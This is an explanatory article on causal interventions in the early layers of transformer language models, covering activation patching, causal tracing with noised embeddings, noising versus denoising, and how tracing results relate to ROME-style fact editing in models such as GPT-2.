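# Causal interventions on the early layers of transformer language models

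## What early hidden states hold and how an intervention on them works

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It computes many thousands of intermediate numbers along the way, and anyone who has the model's weights can inspect or change them. In a causal intervention, a researcher overwrites some of these numbers partway through a run, lets the run finish, and compares the output with that of an unaltered run. Researchers do this to learn which information the model relies on for an answer and which of its parts process that information.

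Researchers intervene on the first few layers because they know exactly what goes into them. But some of the largest effects measured there follow from the design of the transformer and would also appear in a model with random weights.

### From tokens to hidden states

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up a vector, the token embedding, in a table with one row per vocabulary item. "John" gets the same row wherever it appears in a sentence, so the model needs a separate source of information about word order. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this literature, adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position. Newer models typically use rotary position embeddings. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, explains that these act on the vectors that attention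 compares and add nothing to the initial hidden state.

The model then works through a stack of layers, or blocks, each with an attention module and a feed-forward module (MLP, for multilayer perceptron). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the computation at position i like this:

hᵢ(0) = emb(xᵢ) + pos(i)

hᵢ(l) = hᵢ(l−1) + aᵢ(l) + mᵢ(l)

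The vector hᵢ(l) is the hidden state at position i after l blocks, aᵢ(l) is the output of the attention module and mᵢ(l) that of the MLP. The two modules differ in what they take as input:

aᵢ(l) = attn(h₁(l−1), …, hᵢ(l−1))

mᵢ(l) = MLP(hᵢ(l−1) + aᵢ(l))

An attention module consists of several heads that run in parallel. For each position i, a head assigns a weight Aᵢⱼ to every position j ≤ i and adds the vector O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V hⱼ to the hidden state at i, where O and V are learned matrices. The MLP processes each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention, and only from earlier positions to later ones.

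*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at each position the residual stream. Every module takes its input from this sum and adds its output back, so the token embedding stays in the sum until a later module cancels it. A last matrix turns the residual stream at the final position into logits, one raw score per vocabulary item, and the probabilities come from those.

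A model with no blocks, which Elhage and colleagues use as their simplest case, shows most clearly how little the starting state contains. It can predict the next token only from the current one, so at best it reproduces the statistics of word pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In block 0, attention heads add information from earlier tokens to every hidden state except that of the first token, which can attend only to itself and so depends on no other token at any depth. Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, made minimal changes to input tokens and followed the resulting shifts through the layers. They found that information from different tokens became more intermixed with depth, and took this as support for the common practice of using the first layers as a stand-in for the input.

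Papers disagree about what "layer 1" means. In the equations above, 0 is the embedding and 1 is the output of the first block, so layer 1 for Meng and colleagues is the first block. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, count blocks from zero, so their head 0.10 is in the first block and their layer 1 is the second. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, copies hidden states at the start of each layer, before its modules run, so layer 0 is the embedding. A difference of one matters little at layer 30, but at the bottom of the model it separates a vector that depends on one token from a vector that depends on many. Block numbers below start from zero, so block 0 is the first block and turns h(0) into h(1).

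### Circuits, probes and interventions

Most of the experiments are used to look for circuits. Wang and colleagues treat a model as a graph whose nodes are its components (heads, MLPs, embeddings) and whose edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, and one way to test a candidate is to disable everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains. In *how to think about activation patching*, an excerpt from the post on attribution patching, Nanda says he has no great definition of a circuit, and that there is no clear line between one long circuit and the many short ones that compose it. Researchers have mostly studied long circuits, from input tokens to output logits, because the words at either end are easy to interpret. These circuits all start in the early layers, so a component there may matter for a task only because it matters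 for nearly any text, for instance by assembling the fragments of a split word.

Probing is an older way to study hidden states. A researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property from the hidden state, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract. But the model may not use that information, so Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues call the evidence from probes correlational in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020).

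Probe scores are especially hard to interpret in early layers. Before block 0 runs, the hidden state depends only on the token and its position, so a flexible enough probe can score well on any property of words by memorising each word's label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task that gives each word a random label. If the probe learns the random labels about as well as the real ones, its score on the real ones is weak evidence that the hidden state encodes the concept.

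Researchers can measure the gap between what a probe decodes and what a model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the hidden state midway through the model into thousands of component directions, called features, then removed small sets of them and counted how often the model's true/false answer flipped. Removing features that had large weights in the probe but little influence on the output, according to a gradient measure, flipped 6 percent of answers. Removing features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13 to 27 percent, depending on how many were removed, while removing random features flipped 1 percent. The gap also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that the relation between a concept and its parent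 category was linearly decodable in all four models tested, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the decoded directions often had only weak control over the predicted word.

Hidden states can also affect a model's prediction when a probe can barely decode them. In vision transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer states that changed the prediction when swapped, even though a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe read the count accurately, but swapping the states didn't change the prediction.

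Interventions test directly whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines them formally. It treats a model as a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. A hard intervention replaces one variable's mechanism with a constant, and everything downstream then recomputes as usual. If the constant is the value the variable takes on a different input, this is an interchange intervention, which most of the literature calls activation patching. Other constants, such as zero or an average, give different kinds of ablation. Vig and colleagues note that researchers can run the same model on the same sentence as often as necessary, with and without an intervention, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

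They also supply the vocabulary for the results, which comes from medical statistics. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. Aspirin is then a mediator, and the part of the drug's effect that passes through it is the indirect effect. In a language model, the change of input corresponds to the drug and an internal component corresponds to the aspirin.

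Their example concerns gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5 and 2.4 percent, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect of the swap is the relative change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To get the indirect effect through a neuron, the researchers leave "nurse" in the text, set that neuron to the value it has with "man", and measure how much the ratio changes. Meng and colleagues use differences in the probability of the right answer. Their total effect is the probability in the clean run minus the probability in the corrupted run. Their indirect effect is the probability in the corrupted run with one state restored minus the probability without that restoration.

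### One task and one number

A standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, which has 12 blocks of 12 heads each. Nanda's clean sentence is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and its natural continuation is "Mary". The corrupted sentence changes a single token, replacing the second "John" with "Mary", so its natural continuation is "John".

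The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a value of 3 means "Mary" is about 20 times as probable as "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, GPT-2 small had a mean difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name and gave that name the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. Its mean probability for the right name was only 49 percent, because other words can also follow.

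*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends the logit difference for exploratory work. A component that only makes names more likely raises both logits equally, so the difference doesn't change. The residual stream is a sum, so apart from a rescaling before the final matrix, each component affects the logit difference in proportion to what it adds to the stream. Probabilities are less regular, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

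To compare patches across prompts, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change that a patch causes by the whole distance between the two runs. Suppose the clean sentence gives a logit difference of 3 and the corrupted one −2. A researcher copies one hidden state from the clean run into the corrupted run, and the difference rises to 1. The fraction of the gap closed is

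(1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 3/5 = 0.6

A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 that it fully restored the clean result. Values in between can mislead. If a patch disrupts the model's handling of names so that "Mary" and "John" become equally likely, the logit difference is 0 and the fraction is 0.4, even though the patch carried no information about the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the individual logits as well. A fixed preference for one name also distorts the result. GPT-2 small favours "John" by about one logit whatever the sentence, and Nanda removes this bias by averaging over pairs with the clean and corrupted roles exchanged.

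The choice of sentence pair also limits what a patch can find. Both sentences are in English, and in both the next word is a name that follows the same construction. Components that handle these shared features do the same thing in both runs, so copying their output across changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the Italian translation locates where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it processes the landmark.

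### Effects that the architecture guarantees

An intervention can overwrite the hidden states at every position of one layer with those from another prompt that has the same number of tokens. By the update equation, the states after each block depend only on the states before it, so the run matches the other prompt's run from the patched layer upwards and produces the same output. The fraction of the gap closed is 1 at every layer, for any task and any weights, so a patch is informative only when it covers just part of a layer. In Geiger and colleagues' terms, the full set of states at a layer completely mediates the effect of the input, so the indirect effect equals the total effect.

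Patching even a single position at layer 0 can have a guaranteed effect. The state hᵢ(0) depends only on the token and its position, so overwriting it with another token's state at that position gives the model the same starting vectors as typing the other token. In the IOI pair, copying the clean h(0) at the second subject into the corrupted run turns the corrupted sentence into the clean one. The logit difference goes from −2 to 3, and the fraction is 1. Nanda calls this early-layer result "obviously the case". Patching the final position at the top of the model has the same guaranteed effect, because the logits come from that position alone. Patching a position before the changed token always gives a fraction of 0, because its states are the same in both runs at every layer.

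Vig and colleagues patched individual neurons, meaning single coordinates of the hidden state at the profession word, and compared the top 5 percent of neurons in each layer. The word embeddings and the first hidden layer had the strongest effects. The architecture partly guarantees this, because all the coordinates of the embedding together carry the entire total effect, whereas in higher layers some of the information about the profession has already moved to other positions. They also found that a tiny fraction of neurons, mostly in those two bottom layers, matched the effect of patching all neurons at once. This finding is more informative because the architecture does not guarantee that so few neurons will carry so much of the effect.

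Destructive interventions at the input have the same weakness. As Nanda remarks in *how to think about activation patching*, setting the input tokens to zero will ruin performance on any task, and doing so probably teaches us little. Large effects just above the embedding can also be uninformative, though they aren't strictly guaranteed. Zhang and Nanda set aside the large effects they saw in the first three layers when patching MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, reasoning that MLP0, the feed-forward module of block 0, strongly influences GPT-2's output on any task.

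The first informative measurement compares h(0) with h(1). If a researcher patches the changed position after block 0 instead of before it, later positions have already attended to the corrupted token and retain information from it. Any shortfall from 1 is due to what block 0's attention heads had already passed to those positions.

Replacing a state is equivalent to replacing a token only under two conditions. First, the new vector must belong to an actual token. Causal tracing adds random noise to an embedding, which generally produces a vector that no token has, so the run that follows corresponds to no text. Second, the token must enter the model only once, at the bottom, which is not true of some recent models. Raschka's *per layer embeddings* describes how, in Google's Gemma 4 family, every block also takes a vector looked up for the token, scales it using the hidden state, and adds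 it to the residual stream. According to Grootendorst, only the small Gemma 4 models do this. In those models, all the later lookups still use the old token after h(0) is overwritten.

*STEM* (2026) shows how much information those lookups can carry. It replaces part of each MLP with a table of token-specific vectors. Swapping in the table entries for "Germany" made the model write about Berlin instead of Madrid, even though the text still contained "Spain".

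### Denoising and noising

The IOI patch above went from the clean run into the corrupted one, which is called denoising. Noising patches in the opposite direction. The fraction of the gap closed is always measured from the unpatched run towards the run that supplied the patch, so the same logit difference can give different fractions. A logit difference of 1 gives a fraction of 0.6 after denoising, but (1 − 3)/(−2 − 3), or 0.4, after noising.

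Denoising tests whether the patched state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether that state is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show how much the results can differ, using an example in which two components, A and B, both feed a third, C, on which the output depends.

| How C depends on A and B | Denoise A alone | Noise A alone |
|---|---|---|
| AND: C needs both | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The behaviour breaks |
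| OR: either one is enough | The behaviour returns | No effect, because B is still clean |

The same is true of B. A researcher who only denoises will therefore miss both components of an AND, and one who only noises will miss both components of an OR. Real models contain both structures. A later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an AND, while backup heads, which Wang and colleagues found taking over when they disabled other heads in the IOI circuit, behave like an OR. The compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70 percent of the lost contribution, so the original component is still detectable but looks less important than it is.

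They also work through an invented circuit in the first two blocks. A head in block 0 copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in block 1 responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of two random words. Noising shows that both embeddings, the head and the neuron are necessary. Denoising one item at a time picks out only the neuron, since restoring either embedding leaves the other one wrong. Restoring the neuron works because its clean value already includes the results of the earlier steps. A successful denoising patch therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit that all the relevant information passes through, but it can miss the steps before it.

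This example also shows where the layer 0 guarantee stops holding. When the corrupted prompt replaces two words with random ones, denoising either embedding alone does not restore the answer. If the prompt changes only "Nobel", denoising that embedding fully restores the answer and noising it fully destroys the answer, as in any pair of prompts that differ by one token. Denoising and noising can imply different importance for that position only after block 0 has run.

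## Corrupting token embeddings and restoring later states

The simplest way to corrupt a run is to change a word in the text. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used such changes to bring mediation analysis to language models. Two years later, Meng and colleagues kept the text the same and added random noise to the token embeddings. Their procedure, causal tracing, became a common way to look for where a model recalls a fact. However, replacing a word and adding noise can identify different components, and one of the differences concerns a head in block 0.

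### Changing a word

Vig and colleagues built 2,873 test cases, including the one that replaces "nurse" with "man", from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. They used only professions that GPT-2's tokenizer keeps as single tokens, so each swap changes one embedding. The total effect averaged 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in GPT-2 XL, the largest version. It averaged only 0.12 in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, so the bias comes from training.

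In GPT-2 small, the effects of patching each neuron separately at the profession word sum to only 4.0, compared with a total effect of 112. In the extended version of the study, Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons amplify one another. Some of the gap may come from the measure, because effects on a ratio of probabilities multiply. Twenty neurons that each raise the ratio by 25 percent have individual effects that sum to 5, but together they make the ratio about 87 times as large. On a logit scale, their contributions would add up.

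In GPT-2 small, 4 percent of the neurons were enough to match the full effect, and 57 percent of those came from the embedding and the output of block 0. The effect is not always this concentrated in the bottom layers. When Vig and colleagues replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effect spread across all layers, and only about 30 of the 100 strongest neurons came from the bottom two. They also tested five models outside the GPT-2 family, and none showed GPT-2's steep drop just above the embeddings. In most of them the effect faded gradually with depth, and in one, Transformer-XL, it rose through the first third of the layers. They write that they have no compelling theory to explain this.

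Attention heads gave different results, even within GPT-2. The team used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", replaced "she" with "he", and compared the probabilities of the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". Patching the attention weights of 10 heads had as much effect as patching all 144, and the first six heads the search selected were in blocks 4 and 5. The two results are compatible because the lowest hidden states contain the changed word before any information about it has moved, and the middle heads connect a pronoun to the person it refers to.

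### The three runs of causal tracing

Meng and colleagues wanted to find the hidden states through which GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 blocks, recalls a fact about a named subject, such as the city of the Space Needle. They ran the model three times on each prompt. In the clean run they stored every hidden state. In the corrupted run they added noise to the embedding of every token in the subject's name, before block 0:

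hᵢ(0) := hᵢ(0) + ε

Each coordinate of ε comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of token embeddings over a sample of text. In the third run, a denoising patch, the researchers started from the same noised embeddings but restored the hidden state from the clean run at one token and one layer, then let the model recompute everything downstream.

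A noise vector drawn this way is about three times as long as the distance between a typical embedding and the average embedding, so adding it moves the embedding far outside the region that real tokens occupy. Noise with a smaller standard deviation, σ, barely lowered the answer's probability, so there was almost nothing to restore.

To collect 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL can complete, the team had the model continue prompts from templates and kept the texts in which the right answer came before any other capitalised word. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0 percent on these prompts. With noise added, the average fell to 8.47 percent over ten noise samples per prompt. The paper gives the average total effect as 18.6 percentage points.

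Restoring one hidden state at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 points on average, or about 47 percent of the gap, with the best result at block 15. (The paper numbers blocks from zero in its results but not in its equations.) An appendix lists the restored probability at that block as 15.0 percent, which would be a gain of 6.5 points, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The best layer varies between facts. When the researchers chose the most effective state at the last subject token separately for each fact, the average restored probability was 19.5 percent, though choosing the maximum of many noisy measurements raises the average somewhat.

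Next they tested the MLPs and attention modules separately. Restoring the output of one module had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. Restoring ten MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered 6.6 points, with the best window centred on block 17, while restoring ten attention outputs at the same token recovered 1.6 points. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, with a peak around block 32. The paper calls the location at the subject token the early site and the one at the last prompt token the late site.

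A large effect from restoring a state doesn't show that the MLPs at that token contribute to it, so the team restored a clean hidden state at the subject token as before but froze that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention modules produced no such contrast. A clean early state therefore helps only because later MLPs process it, whereas hidden states in higher layers already contain what those MLPs have added.

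Meng and colleagues inferred from these results that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it to the residual stream at the subject's last token. In their account, attention in higher layers then copies the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. Traces of GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) looked similar. Traces of GPT-2 XL with other kinds of noise, such as Gaussian noise that matched the mean and covariance of real embeddings, also looked similar, but the effects were smaller. Integrated gradients, a method based on derivatives, did not show the same pattern.

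### Why the early site lies in the middle layers

Block 15 is about a third of the way up GPT-2 XL, so the early site is early only relative to the late one. This seems odd at first because the noise enters at the embeddings, so restoring a changed token's h(0) to its clean value should repair the run completely.

Restoring h(0) at the last subject token undoes the corruption completely only when the subject is a single token. "The Space Needle" is split into four tokens, "The", " Space", " Need" and "le". Causal tracing adds noise to all four, so restoring h(0) at the last one gives the model three noised vectors followed by a clean "le", which contains no information about Seattle. The position of the average peak thus depends partly on how many tokens the subjects have.

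According to the summary of earlier work in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026), attention in the early layers first gathers the parts of the subject's name at its last token, and MLPs then add the subject's attributes there. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) calls the second step subject enrichment and places it before attention moves the attribute to the final position. In the clean run, the hidden state at the name's last token therefore represents the whole name after the first step and also contains the answer after the second.

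Restoring a state at a greater depth also helps because fewer blocks remain whose attention heads can mix in the noised states of "The", " Space" and " Need". Dozens remain after block 2, and fewer after block 15. Eventually the advantage reverses, because later positions have already taken their information from the corrupted subject and restoring it can't change them. The effect therefore peaks in between, and a weak effect in the early blocks is not evidence that they contribute little.

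Individual traces fit this account. In "Windows Media Player", the token that mattered for predicting Microsoft was "Windows", and the model did not depend on "Electric" to predict the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric". In both cases the first word is enough to identify the company, so gathering the full name at its last token is less necessary. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers at the last subject token had a more visible effect than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention weights may store some facts in these models, or that models with fewer layers have to collect the name within a layer or two, which would explain the effect without any facts being stored in attention.

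### Noise compared with token replacement

Noised embeddings correspond to no real text, which could distort the results of causal tracing. Zhang and Nanda tested how much this matters by running the same experiments both with noise and by replacing the key token with a similar one. For the experiments on factual recall, they built 145 pairs of prompts from Meng and colleagues' data. The two prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, and they used each prompt once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one.

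Researchers restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL at the last subject token, five adjacent layers at a time. When they corrupted the subject's token embeddings with noise, the effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with different tokens instead, the peak barely stood out. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement, and the discrepancy remained whether they measured the effect by probability or by logit difference.

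The peak may be higher under noise than under replacement partly because noise removes more information about the subject. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with a similar subject, such as the Colosseum, keeps the attributes they share, so patching misses the components that handle those attributes, whereas noise removes the shared attributes along with the specific ones. If so, the higher peak includes recall of all the subject's attributes, while the lower one includes only those that distinguish the two landmarks.

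The results of causal tracing also depend on how many layers are restored together and how the effect is measured. With noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, restoring three, five or ten MLPs together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring them one by one. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring a window of layers may block corrupted information from flowing between them, or that the layers may jointly perform a step that none can perform alone. Under noise, the total effect at the last subject token was 1.74 times the effect at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference, so by the second measure the last token was no longer the main site.

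The comparison on indirect object identification is more directly relevant to early layers. The researchers corrupted the second mention of the subject, the second "John" in the example sentence, either by adding noise to its embedding or by replacing it with the other name. They then restored the output of one attention head at a time in GPT-2 small, over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. Using probability as the metric, they detected one of the three Name Mover heads, which copy the answer to the output, with replacement and none with noise. They detected one of the two Duplicate Token heads, which mark a name as repeated, with noise and neither with replacement.

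On clean prompts, head 0.10 in block 0 attends from the second mention of the subject to the first and signals the repetition, which helps the model choose the other name. Strangely, when the token embeddings were corrupted with noise, restoring this head's clean output appeared to hurt the model's answer. The effect was clearly negative when measured by probability or by KL divergence (a measure of the distance between two output distributions), and negative but smaller when measured by logit difference. The anomaly disappeared when the embeddings were corrupted by replacement instead of noise.

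Zhang and Nanda attribute this to the head's position in block 0, where it takes the noised embedding as direct input. Its attention pattern largely disappeared in the corrupted run. This explains why the repetition signal is missing from that run, but it doesn't quite explain why restoring the clean signal makes the answer worse. Presumably the later heads that use the signal are also in an abnormal state and respond to it differently.

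Measurements on those later heads, the Name Movers, support this. On clean prompts, they gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. After replacement, they behaved the same way with the two names exchanged. After noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. A model that simply lacked the information about which name was repeated might also reasonably do this, so the split alone is weak evidence of damage. A restoration experiment gives stronger evidence. The Name Movers' attention depends largely on an earlier group, the S-Inhibition heads. Restoring the clean outputs of these heads closed the whole gap after replacement (a fraction of 1.04) but only 0.49 of it after noise, so something else in the noised run was still interfering.

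Other tasks show that the disagreement has no fixed direction:

- When GPT-2 small had to complete a year later than a given one, noise and replacement detected mostly different heads. Those found by replacement agreed better with earlier circuit studies.
- In a four-layer model without MLPs that completes the documentation of a Python function, replacement detected three heads of block 0 at the altered token when the measure was logit difference, and noise detected one of them.
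- For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper MLP peak, by up to a factor of four. For multiplication the two methods nearly agreed.

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens wherever possible, because both prompts are then ordinary text and the model could produce all the activations on its own. They call their evidence that noise disrupts the model tentative, and say they do not regard results from noise as illusory or overly inflated. They accept noise as an alternative when no similar token exists or when the replacement would have a different number of tokens. For example, a long, unusual name may have no counterpart of equal length, but a researcher can still add noise to it.

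Noise also had one practical advantage in their data. After replacement, the right name in the indirect object task had a probability of only 0.03, so a component that works against the answer could lower it by at most 0.03. After noise, the probability was 0.13, and the probability measure detected both of the heads known to work against the answer, rather than just one. Logit difference detected both heads under either corruption, so this is more a reason to avoid probability than to prefer noise.

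The choice of which token to corrupt can matter as much as the method. When the researchers corrupted the repeated name, most combinations of method and measure missed at least two of the three Name Movers. Nearly every combination detected all three when the researchers instead corrupted the first mentions of both names.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how language models weigh sources, still uses the original method. It adds noise of three standard deviations to the embeddings of an analyst's presentation and averages over ten draws. It then restores clean states in one region of the text at a time, at each of 64 layers, and measures the fraction of the noise's effect on the model's numerical estimate that this reverses. In some conditions the noise barely moves the estimate, so the denominator is close to zero and the fraction can become enormous. The study limits the influence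 of these extreme values by capping them at the 5th and 95th percentiles.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues supported their account with a second kind of intervention, on the weights. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second matrix W of an MLP as a memory that maps a key vector k, computed from the subject, to a value vector. To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, they first search for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it. They then change the matrix so that it returns v for that key:

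Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Ŵk = v

The matrix C describes how keys vary over a large sample of text, and Λ is the vector that makes the second equation true. Correcting by C keeps the change to other memories small. On average over many facts, edits worked best at the last subject token, and edits to the middle layers, around the 18th, generalised best to rewordings. These results matched the traces, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation.

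In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues found a mismatch between tracing and editing results for individual facts, which averages can hide. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then edited each fact at several layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work better at a layer where that fact's trace is strong. They scored each edit by the fraction it achieved of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. At block 5, ROME's default layer for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many traces also peaked well away from the layers that editing methods use, including some in blocks 0 to 2. These early peaks may partly reflect the general influence of MLP0, because a tracing window centred near the bottom includes it.

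In a regression over all layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent. These figures are less decisive than they look because ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last. The choice of layer probably explains so much because edits at the last layer fail, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain.

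However, limited variation can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with four editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added most when the researchers edited the model to give the right answer on a noised subject, the same kind of input that causal tracing uses. They conclude that the noised input connects the two measurements. This fits the concern that a trace partly describes how a model behaves under noise.

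Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing shows where hidden states carry information about a fact, but they distinguish this from where changing the weights will best alter the fact. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit at one layer can override the contributions of others. One difficulty with this idea, they note, is that swapping layers in a transformer badly damages its performance, so where information enters the residual stream ought to matter.

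*Factual Association*, a teaching page from the lab of David Bau, who co-invented causal tracing, describes the critique differently. According to the page, recalling a fact involves many parameters and layers, so a local edit can be incomplete or have unintended effects. Hase and colleagues' main experiment raises a separate objection, since most of its edits succeeded and the puzzle was that they succeeded in so many places.

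Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, dispute that the edited weights store facts. The knowledge neuron thesis holds that MLPs work like a memory from which the model retrieves knowledge. They argue that an edit to real knowledge should carry over to whatever follows from it. If an edit makes the model say that the capital of Canada is Rome, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". If an edit changes what the model says a dentist does about a toothache, it should also change what the model says about tooth pain. Edits made with ROME failed both kinds of test.

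They also showed that the same methods work on grammar. In BERT, a model that fills in blanks, they traced the choice between singular ("this", "that") and plural ("these", "those") words to two neurons, one for each. They conclude that MLPs store patterns of which tokens follow which, and that these patterns are not knowledge.

The failed reversal test casts doubt on the use of the word "knowledge" more than on causal tracing. Meng and colleagues had already reported that their edits work in one direction and that the reversed form of a fact needs a second edit. Causal tracing only measures how much restoring a state raises the probability of one answer to one prompt. But Niu and colleagues also found that the division of work between MLPs and attention modules was more idiosyncratic than Meng and colleagues had proposed, which does challenge the tracing result.

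### Redundant paths and masked diffusion models

If a fact can reach the output by several routes, a trace may identify a state that is sufficient even though the model can also compute the fact elsewhere. Hochman and colleagues tested for such routes in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using replacement instead of noise. Their prompts have the form "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and each has a counterpart with another entity of the same type and length, such as Bill Gates.

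They first look for the layer after which the entity's hidden states need no more processing, by copying the states from one layer into all the layers above it and checking whether the model still answers "German". Then they search below that layer for the blocks the computation needs. Starting from the clean embeddings, they skip as many blocks as possible by feeding the entity's vectors directly into a higher block, and fill the skipped layers with states from the Bill Gates run. If the answer changes, they have skipped too many blocks. They repeat the search from each block they reach.

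In their worked example, the embeddings of "Angela Merkel" could go straight into block 3 but not into block 4, and the output of block 3 could go straight into block 7. The entity's representation therefore did not need the first three blocks for this fact. For most facts, only a few blocks were necessary, with gaps between them, and the path ended in the early to middle layers. When the researchers continued the search beyond that point, they usually found at least one longer alternative path that ran through deeper layers.

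These backup paths may explain why tracing and editing results disagree. Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit succeeds when it changes a transformation that the entity's representation must undergo, whether or not the fact is stored there. Their results also complicate the older idea that MLPs gradually accumulate a fact across a single stretch of middle layers, since the model can skip some of those layers and still answer correctly.

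GPT-2 predicts from left to right, so the last token of a name is the first position at which the whole name is available. Models that attend in both directions can be used to test whether this is why the last subject token matters. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, applied causal tracing to such models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps. Every token of a name can receive information from all the others from block 0 onwards, so nothing in the architecture favours the last one.

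Park and Jo compared two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, with left-to-right models of the same size and depth. They added noise of three standard deviations to the subject's token embeddings and restored clean states as Meng and colleagues had done. All four models had the same early site, at the last subject token in the early to middle layers, and the MLPs accounted for most of the effect. Dream is weak evidence that this site does not depend on left-to-right attention, because its training started from the weights of its partner, Qwen2.5, and both models also showed a smaller effect of attention in the early layers. LLaDA is better evidence because it was trained from scratch.

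The peaks were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. This held even when Park and Jo compared facts to which both models in a pair gave similar clean probabilities, so lower confidence alone does not explain the difference. Edits also worked best at the last subject token, but in the diffusion models they still worked well at the first subject token and became much less effective only after the end of the name. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced site but did not match it exactly, as expected from Hase and colleagues' results. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit in each model by directly measuring how well edits worked.

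## Replacing hidden states layer by layer

Researchers can patch hidden states between two ordinary prompts, without adding the noise used in causal tracing. Patching one state at a time, at every layer and token position, produces a layer-by-position grid that shows where the difference between the two prompts can still change the answer.

### The sweep on indirect object identification

The two IOI prompts differ in one token, the second "John", which becomes "Mary" in the corrupted prompt. In each run, the researcher denoises one hidden state, replacing its corrupted value with the clean one, and records the fraction of the gap closed. GPT-2 small splits each prompt into 14 tokens, so patching every token's state before each of the model's 12 blocks takes 168 runs.

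The architecture alone determines the results of the 108 patches at the nine tokens before the changed name and the five remaining patches at layer 0. The effects of the other 55 patches depend on what the model has learned.

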